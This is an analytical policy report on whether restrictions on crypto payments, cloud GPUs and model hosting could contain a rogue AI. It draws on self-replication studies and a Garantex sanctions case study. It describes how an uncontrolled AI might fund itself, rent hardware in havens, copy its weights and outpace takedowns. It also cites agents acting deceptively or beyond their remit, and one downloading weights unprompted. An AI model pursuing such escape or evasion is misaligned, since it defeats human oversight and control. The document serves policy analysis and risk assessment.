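# Regulatory arbitrage after a rogue AI incident: offshore exchanges, decentralized GPU markets and foreign model hosts

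## What is regulatory arbitrage, and why might it matter after a rogue AI incident?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a weaker rule, usually by moving it to another country or giving it another legal form, while barely changing the activity itself. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, locates the practice in the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, takes a simple example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company would get better governance from Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although its business is the same either way.

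### Three ways around a rule

Customers who cannot get a service at home can buy it from a supplier abroad, and on the internet they can do so without traveling. Froomkin (1996) described in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* how people with an internet connection can structure their messages and purchases so that a foreign country's rules apply. One example was the anonymous remailer, a volunteer-run computer that strips the sender's name from an email and passes it on. A user could chain remailers in several countries, and anyone trying to identify them would need lawyers in every one of those countries.

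The supplier can move instead. Pollman recounts that Apple put billions in profits into subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish law, then shifted the arrangement to Jersey when Ireland cracked down.

A service can also avoid a rule by changing its form while staying where it is. Uber does not classify its drivers as employees. The online radio service Pandora bought a broadcast station to claim the lower royalty rates available to businesses that do both kinds of radio. Software that no single company operates can also replace a company-run service, and a rule written for companies then has nobody to apply to.

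Real cases mix the three. Before Europe's data protection law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users, though neither the users nor the company moved. Much of this is lawful. Lawyers distinguish such avoidance from evasion, which is unlawful, but the border is blurry enough that one scholar coined "avoision" for the cases in between. Restrictions on payments and computing lead to both avoidance and evasion.

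Gaps between national laws are everywhere, so Pollman asks why there is not more arbitrage. One reason is that laws come in bundles. A firm that leaves a strict country also gives up some of its investors, skilled workers and public standing, and the benefit of looser rules has to outweigh those losses. Froomkin likewise expected the internet to weaken some rules far more than others. Censorship would become nearly impossible to enforce and securities law would suffer, but the income tax would mostly survive. An AI system that has escaped its owners has no investors or public standing to lose, but its need for supplies could keep it from moving.

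### What a rogue AI would need

In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside the control of any person or organization entitled to direct it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, use a narrower definition that also requires the system to pursue its own goals. For a regulator, the lack of a controller is more urgent than the system's goals. Ordinary AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks, depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computing and money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that stopping such an agent is trivial because the sponsor can end the process or cancel the credentials.

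Without a sponsor, the agent has to find three things for itself: money it can hold and spend, hardware to run on, and a copy of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Governments can restrict access to each. A post-incident restriction is a rule that a government adopts in response to a harmful or alarming event involving AI. The agent may be able to avoid each of the likely restrictions by using a haven, a country or provider that does not apply or enforce the restriction.

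**Money.** Banks must verify customers' identities before serving them, a rule called "know your customer" (KYC), and an AI has no identity documents to show. Cryptocurrency avoids this check. A shared public ledger records what each address holds, and whoever has an address's secret key can spend its funds without giving a name. Marino and Juels explain that no authority can generally freeze such an account or reverse a payment, so governments concentrate on the places where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy. The most important are exchanges, businesses that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other tokens. Exchanges are a chokepoint because many users depend on a few of them, so a rule that binds those few reaches all of their users. Governments can also act through stablecoins, tokens pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, because the issuer can often freeze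 them.

After an incident, a government could tighten identity checks at exchanges, press stablecoin issuers to freeze suspect funds, or impose sanctions. A sanctions designation formally lists a person or company and bars everyone under that government's law from dealing with them, as the United States did with the Russian exchange Garantex. Secondary sanctions also penalize foreigners for dealing with a listed party, even when no domestic party is involved. Users could avoid these measures through an offshore exchange, which serves customers in countries whose rules it does not follow. Marino and Juels list exchanges and stablecoins with poor identity checks among the known methods of circumvention. They also note that as more sellers accept stablecoins, users have less need for an exchange.

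**Hardware.** Large AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Most users rent data-center GPUs by the hour from cloud companies, and a government could require those companies to identify their customers and turn some away. Qu and colleagues treat accounts that require proof of identity as a choke point even for an AI agent that earns its own money, because a host can shut the agent down however much money it has. A renter who is turned away might go to a cloud company in a country without the rule, or to a decentralized GPU market, a platform that matches renters with many independent GPU owners, usually for payment in cryptocurrency. Moving to a decentralized market changes the type of provider as well as the location, since there may be no central company that holds the machines.

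The developers of the best-known commercial models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists three ways for agents to start more agents: using somebody else's paid access to a commercial model, running an open-weight model on computers they have obtained, or copying their own closed weights off the developer's servers. A government could therefore order model hosts, which include sites that distribute weights and services that run models for customers, to withdraw a dangerous model. A rogue AI could get around that order by using a host abroad or a copy that somebody had already downloaded.

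These restrictions all apply to trade, so they don't stop an AI that steals instead of buying. Crawley and Tanaka include stolen credentials and hacked machines in their scenarios, and cite as the precedent cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Identity checks at a cloud company, at home or abroad, don't prevent this kind of theft. If the legal market closes, some of the activity may shift to theft without crossing any border.

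### How close current systems are

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a working copy of itself, including its weights, code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that AI systems had shown this kind of persistence only in certain laboratory settings. One obstacle it identified was that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computing. This is some evidence that such checks work, and it is also why providers that don't use them matter so much.

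The copying itself has since become much easier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. The commercial models installed a copy of an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts and needed only one data-center GPU. In a further test, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, without human involvement after the first instruction. In a few runs, an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the best-known public model host, instead of copying them,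 which nobody had suggested.

The targets were easy, each with a single known kind of flaw and no defenses, and the researchers told the models to do it. Whether a copy could last in the wild is a separate question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed point in opposite directions. But their review only covers systems up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied models of about the same age. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of the skills needed for replication were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments.

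A program needs very little intelligence to pay for its own servers, but earning the money to do so is still an unsolved problem. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a program with a few fixed rules that shares media files from rented servers, pays the rent in Bitcoin and leases more servers when it has money to spare. It was tested on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a real server marketplace. Starting with a gift of €10,000, it grew to 33 servers before running out of money on day 153. With a simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days without a human operator. These were ordinary servers, which are much cheaper than GPUs, and the income was an assumption.

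Earning that income is harder. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test of freelance work in which the best agents completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, though newer models would probably do better. They also report an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that, according to its maker, costs around a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week if it runs continuously. These two figures prove little because they come from different systems and leave out other expenses, but they suggest that the gap between income and cost may already be narrow for a cheap model doing the right kind of work.

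There is little evidence on whether an AI would attempt any of this unprompted. The evaluation organization METR studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish the job or appear to, but METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems, looks more like reckless pursuit of a task than a bid for independence.

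### Who would use the haven

A rogue AI might seek out a lax exchange or cloud provider itself. Or a person or firm might supply the machines it runs on, either knowingly or because they rent to anyone who pays. Air and colleagues draw a similar distinction between people who deliberately release self-copying agents and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. This difference matters a lot when designing restrictions, because a rule that stops one of these users can miss the other.

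Identity checks are an obstacle to an AI with no identity documents, but a human accomplice can open the account in their own name and hand over the password. Fines, prosecution and sanctions designations threaten a company with an office, a bank account and foreign customers, but an AI can't be imprisoned, and a designation affects it only if its suppliers act on it. Freezing a stablecoin hurts both the company and the AI, provided someone can identify the address to freeze.

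Human hosts also differ from one another. Qu and colleagues argue that liability assumes an identifiable owner who can still be held responsible, and that it will not deter people who release an agent anonymously as an experiment, out of ideology or from malice. They also expect some developers to find independence profitable, since an agent that does not rely on any one platform is harder to suspend. Their argument seems right for anonymous enthusiasts but is less persuasive for commercial suppliers like exchanges, data centers and model hosts, whose names are known and who mostly want to stay in business. The effect of a restriction may depend on whether a rogue AI can operate without these suppliers.

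### The question

When a restriction takes effect, some of the activity it targets stops and some moves to another place, provider or method. This movement is called displacement. The leakage rate is the share of the activity stopped in one place that reappears elsewhere. If a rule ends 100 rentals at home and 30 of them turn up abroad, the leakage rate is 30%. The futility argument is that a restriction will fail because the activity will continue elsewhere, which amounts to predicting a leakage rate close to 100%. The argument is older than the AI debate. *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Sykes, 2001) summarizes early internet thinkers' version of it, that governments cannot stop foreign content at the border and that a provider under pressure can cheaply relocate.

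Qu and colleagues make a more careful claim about self-funding agents, that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", meaning that some would survive any crackdown, but fewer. It is disputable whether that would be enough. They think even a handful could do outsized damage. But in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population grows only while additions outpace losses, so an imperfect rule that raises losses might still make the population shrink.

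Displacement can also change the politics of regulation. Pollman notes that the usual remedy for regulatory arbitrage is harmonization, the adoption of the same rule in many countries. Each visible case of activity moving to escape a rule is an argument both for harmonization and for giving up on the rule. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, and that the available controls lie increasingly in shared frameworks and collective action. Does displacement defeat restrictions on payments, computing and model weights, merely weaken them, or create demand for the international rules that would make them effective?

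## When does displacement make a restriction pointless?

The claim that a restricted activity will just move elsewhere belongs to a family of objections that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a book about the arguments opponents of political reform have used since the French Revolution. He named three of them in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture that previewed the book. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important. The jeopardy thesis is that it may work but will endanger some earlier achievement.

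Critics could raise three objections to a rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers after a rogue AI incident: it would drive AI agents to hosts nobody monitors (perversity), the same agents would run abroad (futility), and ordinary users would lose their privacy (jeopardy).

Hirschman's own examples of futility were sweeping. Opponents of universal suffrage claimed that it would be a cosmetic change, and opponents of the welfare state claimed that its real beneficiaries were administrators and social workers. The displacement version is narrower and easier to test, because it specifies how the reform would fail. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, mentions a close relative, the claim that it does no good for just one nation to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Written out in full, the displacement version has four premises:

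1. Another country or provider will supply the restricted service.
2. Users can move there cheaply.
3. The haven has room for them.
4. The activity does as much harm there as it did at home.

If all four are true, the restriction achieves nothing. People who make the argument usually offer evidence only for the existence of a haven.

### Hirschman's objections and his critics

Hirschman was suspicious of such arguments because people use them almost automatically, in situations that have little in common, though he did not think they are always false. Sunstein adds that people tend to believe what they would like to be true, so someone who dislikes a reform will welcome the claim that it can't work.

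In a follow-up article for The American Prospect, Hirschman described a case that closely resembles regulatory arbitrage. American reformers wanted to deduct child support automatically from absent fathers' wages, as Wisconsin already did. A memorandum listed ways fathers might escape, such as working off the books or moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought it important to consider these possibilities in advance, but pointed out that we learn very little about how many people will use an escape by imagining it. Disappearing is a large sacrifice, because a father has to give up his job and his name.

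He also noted that reformers can't foresee all the remedies they will devise once trouble occurs. People who argue that displacement makes a restriction futile usually assume that the government's first rule is also its last, but officials who see an activity move can act against the haven next.

Hirschman thought it difficult to argue that a reform is both perverse and futile, because it can't both backfire badly and have no effect. The conservative magazine Chronicles doubted that the two arguments exclude each other, at least for the modern welfare state. This doubt seems justified for displacement, because a crackdown could leave the number of rogue agents unchanged and still make things worse by moving them somewhere more dangerous.

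Chronicles also complained that Hirschman treated failed predictions from the past as a sign that present ones are wrong or exaggerated. The Mises Review, a libertarian publication, thought he was unwilling to confront free-market theory directly. *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* (2006), a post on the blog God of the Machine, argued that reformers always consider their aims noble, so critics who may not argue perversity, futility or jeopardy have very little left to say. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, agreed that people misuse these arguments but added that the arguments may convey "warnings of the greatest practical urgency". Dunn also thought that a bias for hope is no better than a bias for despair when judging facts.

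These critics are right that classifying an argument doesn't refute it, and Hirschman came close to agreeing. He told reformers to take the objections seriously because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also criticized reformers for claiming that disaster will follow unless their own measure passes. A government will be tempted to make that claim after a rogue AI incident, when it may want to act before asking where the restricted activity will move.

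Dunn noticed that futility, even when real, is a fairly weak reason for inaction, because hearing that a measure will achieve nothing deters people less than hearing that it will do harm. But this only helps the case for measures with almost no downsides. Identity checks cost money and reduce privacy, and even modest losses of either aren't justified if the checks achieve nothing.

Sunstein advises testing the claim that a measure is futile. People who make that claim usually mean that the measure's effect is small compared with the problem, and rarely that it has no effect. In his example, an antismoking measure prevents 1,000 deaths a year. That is a small share of the roughly 480,000 Americans smoking kills annually, but if each life is worth $10 million, the benefit is $10 billion. For rogue AI, too, the relevant comparison is between what a restriction prevents and what it costs.

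A related objection is that a leaky national rule could reduce support for a better, international one. Sunstein, writing about mild measures such as warning labels, found no good evidence that weak reforms often distract from better ones, and thought it might be more plausible that a modest reform builds support for a stronger one.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate (L), which is the activity gained elsewhere divided by the activity stopped at home, turns the dispute into a question of quantity:

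Net reduction = (1 − L) × activity stopped at home

If a rule shuts down 1,000 rented machines and causes 600 more to start up abroad, L is 60% and the net reduction is 400 machines. L can reach 100%, making the rule completely futile, even when nothing moves across a border. For example, drivers may respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which economists call the Peltzman effect. Sunstein notes that Sam Peltzman's original 1975 study found that the extra risk fully offset the benefit.

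Only machines that start up abroad as a result of the rule count as displacement, and nobody can observe how many would have started up there without it. The closest real measurements come from cryptocurrency crackdowns, some of which shrank an activity while others only moved it.

Knowing L precisely is not enough to judge whether a restriction was worthwhile, because a machine in a haven may do more or less harm than the one it replaces. Suppose each machine does harm h at home and k in the haven. Stopping S machines removes S × h of harm, and the displaced machines add L × S × k, so total harm falls only if L is less than h ÷ k.

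If a machine does half as much harm in the haven, the restriction reduces total harm even when every machine moves. But if it does twice as much harm there, the restriction increases total harm once more than half of the machines move. In that second case, with 1,000 machines and a leakage rate of 80%, there would be 200 fewer machines but 60% more harm.

Displaced activity may do less harm because it costs more. A user on a fixed budget who has to pay 50% more per hour gets a third fewer hours of computing. A researcher who calculates L by counting customers instead of hours will miss this loss. Displaced activity may also be slower, and moving takes time. In an emergency, a week's interruption could be valuable even if all the activity later resumes elsewhere.

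Displacement could make monitoring harder or easier. A regulated cloud company knows who its customers are and can answer a court order, so investigators lose information when a suspect moves to an anonymous host. But if most of the displaced activity moves to a handful of providers, investigators know where to look, and suspicious customers no longer blend in with honest ones.

### Why copies are different from customers

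If 5% of ordinary customers find a haven after a crackdown, the haven serves roughly that 5% until new customers arrive, because ordinary customers don't multiply. They pay with money they earn elsewhere, and many will give up the service if it becomes too much trouble.

AI agents that can copy themselves may grow from a small number to a large one once they move somewhere a restriction doesn't apply. But they have to earn enough to pay for their computing, and authorities could eliminate them without ever catching all of them at once, by making sure copies are lost faster than new ones start.

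Qu and colleagues state two conditions for an agent to keep going without a human sponsor. The first concerns money:

expected revenue ≥ operating cost

An agent's operating costs include running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and money spent on failed attempts. Post-incident restrictions can raise most of these. A ban on renting servers domestically may force an agent to use a more expensive host, sanctions on an exchange may raise its transaction fees, and an unreliable haven will cause more failures. Qu and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time. One narrow line of work, or intermittent operation, could be enough.

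Their second condition concerns numbers:

rate of starting copies > rate of takedown

If every 100 copies start 5 new ones a day, the population shrinks by 20% a day when 25 of the 100 are lost daily and grows by 4% a day when only 1 is.

The two conditions are linked because a new copy costs money. An agent that only breaks even can keep itself running but can't pay for another copy, so continued takedowns will shrink the population. Qu and colleagues also describe agents that share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. Paying the developer would leave less money for copying, and anyone able to freeze a shared wallet could cripple every copy that depends on it. Agents that steal computing instead of renting it avoid most of the first condition but still face the second.

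### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 copies of a rogue AI are running, 9,700 on regulated hosts and 300 in havens. Every 100 copies start five more each day on the same kind of host. After an incident, authorities take down 25% of the copies on regulated hosts each day, but only 1% of those in havens. The havens have room for 800 copies.

On regulated hosts, the population shrinks by 20% a day, leaving about 12 copies after 30 days (9,700 × 0.8³⁰). In the havens, the population grows by 4% a day and reaches the limit of 800 after about 25 days. By day 30, the total has fallen by about 92%, from 10,000 to about 812, but the AI has survived and will continue to do so as long as the havens stay open on the same terms.

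Suppose that each copy earns $10 a day, costs $8 a day to run and needs $40 to set up another. Its daily surplus of $2 pays for a new copy every 20 days, which gives the growth rate of 5%. If costs in the havens rise to $9, the surplus and the rate of copying both halve. At $9.60, the rate falls to 1% a day, just enough to replace the copies that authorities take down, so the population stops growing even though each copy still makes money. Above $10, each copy loses money.

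The table shows how the outcome depends on the havens' capacity and price. Everything else stays the same.

| Havens | Total copies after 30 days | Fall from 10,000 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for 300, daily cost $8 | 312 | 97% | Stays at about 300 |
| Room for 800, daily cost $8 | 812 | 92% | Stays at about 800 |
| Room for 8,000, daily cost $8 | 985 | 90% | Reaches 8,000 around day 84 |
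| Unlimited room, daily cost $8 | 985 | 90% | Passes 10,000 around day 90 |
| Room for 800, daily cost $9 | 481 | 95% | Reaches 800 around day 66 |
| Room for 800, daily cost $10 | 234 | 98% | Shrinks towards zero |

After 30 days, all six cases look like successes, but with unlimited havens the population is back to its original size two months later. A leakage rate based on simple counts before and after the crackdown would be just as misleading, because in the unlimited case it would rise from about 7% on day 30 to just over 100% on day 90. A low leakage rate soon after a crackdown is weak evidence that the crackdown has worked on a population that copies itself.

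So far, none of the copies have moved. All those in the havens descend from the 300 that were already there. Now suppose copies on regulated hosts can start new copies in havens instead, wherever there is room. If the havens can hold only 800, they fill up within two days, and about 800 copies are running after a month, much as before. If the havens are unlimited, about 6,400 copies are running after a month, a fall of only 36%, and the population passes 10,000 around day 42. Easy movement therefore weakens a restriction much more when havens are large, so the capacity of decentralized GPU markets matters as much as their lack of identity checks.

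In practice, these rates would not stay constant. Qu and colleagues expect the most advanced agents to change tactics in response to countermeasures, which could push the takedown rate well below 25%. They also report that current agents accumulate errors over long tasks, so they may not sustain growth of 5% a day. Authorities could adapt too. In the original example, they could make the population shrink without closing the havens by raising the takedown rate there from 1% to 6%.

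### Survival and scale

How much the surviving 800 copies matter depends on the kind of harm. Fraud, spam and projects that need a lot of computing power grow with the number of copies, so a 92% fall is a large benefit. The fall gives much less protection against harms that a single copy might be enough to cause, such as publishing a dangerous secret or helping somebody build a weapon.

Qu and colleagues expect even a few agents to do outsized damage. They cite as precedents early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. Botnets only partly support the point, because much of the damage they do depends on having many machines, and a limit on capacity would have reduced that damage.

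The population can also recover from the surviving copies. Suppose authorities lost interest after the first month, the takedown rate on regulated hosts fell to 1% a day, and copies in the havens could start new ones on those hosts. The population would return to 10,000 in about 64 days. A restriction that leaves survivors therefore has to stay in force, and its cost continues, for as long as the havens exist.

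Whether the futility argument holds therefore depends on the government's goal. If the goal is to eliminate a rogue AI, one small haven is enough to defeat the restriction, provided that copies there can pay their costs and replace their losses. If the goal is to reduce the number of copies, the argument holds only if moving is cheap and the havens have ample room. When there is ample room but moving is expensive, the restriction still gives the government time, about three months in the example. Showing that a restriction won't reduce the number of copies therefore requires evidence about the havens' prices and capacity, not just the existence of a lax provider.

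## What happened when governments sanctioned Suex and Garantex?

In September 2021, the United States sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange, Suex, for the first time. Over the next five years it sanctioned several more, most of them run from Moscow. Court papers, leaked files and the public ledger make this the best-documented case of people moving to escape a restriction on cryptocurrency payments.

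Most of the figures come from Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs, which sell tools for tracing cryptocurrency and so benefit when sanctions evasion looks like a large problem. The ledger shows only addresses, and each firm uses its own methods to decide which of them belong to which exchange. An exchange's total volume also includes all of its customers' trading, much of which may have nothing to do with crime.

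### Suex and Chatex

The first target was Suex, an exchange registered in Prague with offices in Moscow and St. Petersburg. The Block's *US Treasury sanctions Russia-based crypto exchange for laundering over $160 million* (2021) lists ransomware gangs, scammers and a defunct exchange called BTC-e among the sources of the money. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, usually in cryptocurrency. In *Treasury Takes Robust Actions to Counter Ransomware* (2021), the U.S. Treasury linked Suex to at least eight ransomware strains and said that over 40% of the exchange's known transactions involved illicit actors.

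Suex was a "nested" exchange, which means it traded through accounts at a larger one. TRM Labs' *Treasury Designates Cryptocurrency Exchange Chatex* explains that these accounts and a supply of cash from unknown sources let Suex exchange its clients' cryptocurrency for banknotes. Ransomware gangs could trade through Suex's accounts instead of opening their own at the larger exchange.

Few businesses offered this service on such a scale. Chainalysis, quoted in Finance Magnates' *US Treasury Sanctions for the First Time a Crypto Exchange*, had identified 273 deposit addresses that received 55% of the money sent from illicit addresses in 2020, several of which belonged to Suex. A nested exchange is also unusually easy to cut off, because the larger exchange can close its accounts without any government having to act in Moscow. The Treasury encouraged such closures by warning that foreign companies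 dealing with Suex might face sanctions themselves.

Seven weeks later, in November 2021, the Treasury designated a second exchange, Chatex. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Continues to Counter Ransomware as Part of Whole-of-Government Effort*, Chatex had been using Suex to make transactions, much as Suex used the larger exchange. A TRM Labs executive called Chatex "an alter ego of Suex" in OCCRP's *U.S. Authorities Target Ransomware, Sanction Another Crypto Exchange*. But Chatex opened in September 2018, three years before the Suex designation, so Suex's owners did not set it up as a replacement to escape sanctions. *Virtual Currency Exchange SUEX Sanctioned by U.S* (Rubenfeld and Disalvatore, 2021) had reported on the day of the first designation that a Suex co-founder had since formed a "cryptobank" for transfers over Telegram.

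Estimates of how much of Chatex's business was criminal differ widely. Chainalysis counted at least $77.5 million in bitcoin received since 2018, more than $17 million of it (about 22%) from illegal sources. The Treasury traced over half of Chatex's known transactions to "illicit or high-risk activities", a broader category that includes dealings with other exchanges the Treasury considered risky.

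The Treasury also designated three companies that had set up Chatex's infrastructure. Latvia suspended one of them and Estonia revoked the license of another. There is little public evidence of how much business Suex or Chatex did after that, so it is hard to say whether their customers gave up or went elsewhere. Those who wanted another exchange could have used Garantex, a much larger one that operated from the same Moscow skyscraper complex, Federation Tower.

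### Why Garantex grew after its designation

Garantex opened in 2019 with an Estonian registration. Estonia withdrew its license in February 2022, after the country's Financial Intelligence Unit found serious gaps in its controls and links to wallets that criminals used. This did little to stop Garantex, because most of its operations were already in Moscow and St. Petersburg. The United States sanctioned it on April 5, 2022. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market* announced the decision and connected over $100 million of Garantex's transactions with illicit actors and darknet markets, hidden websites that sell drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods.

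Garantex grew quickly after its designation. Its average monthly inflows rose from $620.8 million in the four months through April 2022 to $1.3 billion from then until October, according to Chainalysis figures in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. In a press release about its work for the US Secret Service, Elliptic (2025) counted more than $60 billion in transactions after the designation, out of the roughly $96 billion that Garantex processed in its lifetime. The remaining $36 billion or so averages $1 billion a month over the three years before the designation, compared with about $1.7 billion a month over the 35 months after.

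The designation probably didn't cause this growth. Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks earlier, and Western sanctions on Russian banks, along with Russia's own limits on moving money abroad, made it harder to turn rubles into other currencies. Garantex offered a way, and ICIJ's *E.U. sanctions Russian crypto exchange Garantex* (2025) reports that it became the largest exchange in Russia. It might have grown even faster without the designation, but the figures show that an American designation alone could not outweigh that demand.

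The sanctions on Garantex displaced few users at first, mainly because the exchange had a large domestic customer base. Chainalysis pointed out that Garantex and most of its users were in Russia, whose government did not enforce American sanctions, so these users had almost no reason to leave.

Garantex also had little need for foreign banks. According to ICIJ, a customer could bring rubles in cash to one of its offices, receive cryptocurrency of the same value, and then exchange that for another country's money. Banks could not block the cash purchase because they took no part in it. The later exchange still required somebody abroad to accept the cryptocurrency, and sanctions had the best chance of working at that step.

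Exchanges outside Russia screen for sanctioned counterparties by checking the addresses they deal with against lists of known sanctioned addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two Garantex administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda, alleges that from early 2023 Garantex evaded this screening by moving its holdings of USDT, the dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, to new addresses every day. By the time a tracing firm had identified an address, Garantex was no longer using it. A Garantex administrator boasted on Telegram that Tether blocked only the wallets on the American sanctions list, and that wallets were added to the list too slowly to keep up. In a video, Garantex also taught customers to send money through a third-party platform when an exchange would have blocked a direct transfer.

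According to the indictment, one American exchange handled over 5,470 transactions with Garantex, worth more than $83 million, between April 2022 and May 2024. Another handled about 3,700, worth $5.5 million. Both exchanges had strong legal reasons to refuse Garantex's business but kept accepting it by mistake. The figures include the months before the daily address changes began, so they don't measure how much the changes helped.

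Garantex also made little effort to identify its customers. Prosecutors found accounts under names such as "Drug", "hacker" and "taliban", with no real information about the people behind them. An AI agent without identity documents could presumably have opened an account, though it would have needed a person to bring cash to the counter.

The designation may even have weakened Garantex's screening. The exchange paid outside firms to flag suspicious transactions until April 2022, then used none until June 2023. The dates suggest that the firms left because of the sanctions, although the indictment does not give a reason. If so, the restriction made the activity it displaced harder to supervise. But the loss was slight, because Garantex had mostly ignored the warnings. Before the designation, it accepted 98% of the about 15,000 deposits that one firm gave its highest risk score.

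Other governments were slow to impose their own sanctions. The European Union did not list Garantex until February 2025, almost three years after the United States, even though the exchange had once held a license from an EU member. For most of that time, a European company could legally deal with Garantex unless another rule prohibited it.

### The seizure of March 2025

Police shut down Garantex's website a week after the EU sanctioned the exchange, according to The Record. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* reports that on March 6, 2025, American officers seized three web addresses, German and Finnish police seized the servers, and the United States froze over $26 million. CoinDesk's *Sanctioned Russian Crypto Exchange Garantex Seized, Operators Charged With Money Laundering* (2025) puts the frozen amount at nearly $28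 million. The Justice Department thanked Tether and Elliptic for their help. Elliptic had spent almost two years working out how to recognize Garantex's changing wallets.

Garantex had survived sanctions for 35 months when it lost its website and servers in a day. It had customers, offices and a tolerant government in Russia, but it depended on servers in Germany and Finland, internet addresses that an American court could seize, and a stablecoin whose issuer cooperated with the police. In *Cryptocurrencies as Instruments of Sanctions Evasion*, a master's thesis about Garantex, Wiltse (2025) concludes that sanctions that rely on banks as chokepoints are becoming porous. That fairly describes the first three years, but the seizure suggests that the chokepoints had moved from banks to stablecoin issuers and server hosts.

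The $26 million loss was small, equal to about 11 hours of Garantex's transactions at the average rate since the designation. The authorities gained more from the information, since they had also obtained earlier copies of the servers, including customer and accounting databases.

Besciokov was never tried on the charges. Indian police arrested him after the seizure, but he died of a heart attack in a Delhi jail in August 2025 while awaiting extradition, his lawyer told ICIJ. Mira Serda remained at large, and the United States offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

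### Grinex and the ruble stablecoin

Garantex's customers soon had a new exchange, Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan. FinanceFeeds' *US Sanctions Russian Crypto Exchange Garantex Again, Targets Its Successor Grinex* cites the tracing firm Global Ledger, which reported in April 2025 that Garantex had moved its funds and customer deposits to Grinex and that both exchanges used the same infrastructure. Digital Moneybox's *US Treasury Doubles Down, Hits Crypto Exchange Garantex with Second Sanction* reports the Treasury's finding that Grinex advertised itself as a response to the freezes.

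The move to the new exchange, Grinex, relied on a ruble stablecoin called A7A5. When Tether froze Garantex's dollar tokens, customers with balances at the exchange faced a loss. According to the Treasury, Garantex and Grinex used A7A5 to repay these customers. They could then hold ruble tokens at Grinex that no Western company could freeze.

The Russian company A7 had launched A7A5 in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025, two months before the seizure, to help businesses make international payments despite sanctions. *The Fugitive Oligarch, The Cryptocurrency, And A 'Wild' Kremlin-Blessed Sanctions Evasion Scheme* identifies the key parties behind A7 as Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, and Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned bank with ties to the Russian military. Garantex's customers could move quickly partly because a state-linked bank had already paid for a substitute, which also served other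 purposes. Users of a service without such a sponsor would have had to wait for someone to build a substitute.

The United States took five months to respond, and by then Grinex had processed billions of dollars. On August 14, 2025, it sanctioned Grinex, three executives, and six partner companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, and sanctioned Garantex for a second time, according to Willkie's *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025). One of those partner companies created A7A5.

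Garantex also continued through services other than Grinex. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) describes an investigation by the exiled Russian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, into two services with ties to Garantex. In October 2024, its researchers posed as an electronics exporter in Hong Kong and took 30 minutes to sign up over Telegram with the first, a payment platform called Exved. An invented Russian importer would pay rubles into a Hong Kong company's account at a bank in Russia, and that company would pay the exporter in dollars, yuan or USDT. Exved's agent gave the researchers a wallet address that had handled over $112 million and had received funds from a sanctioned Garantex wallet.

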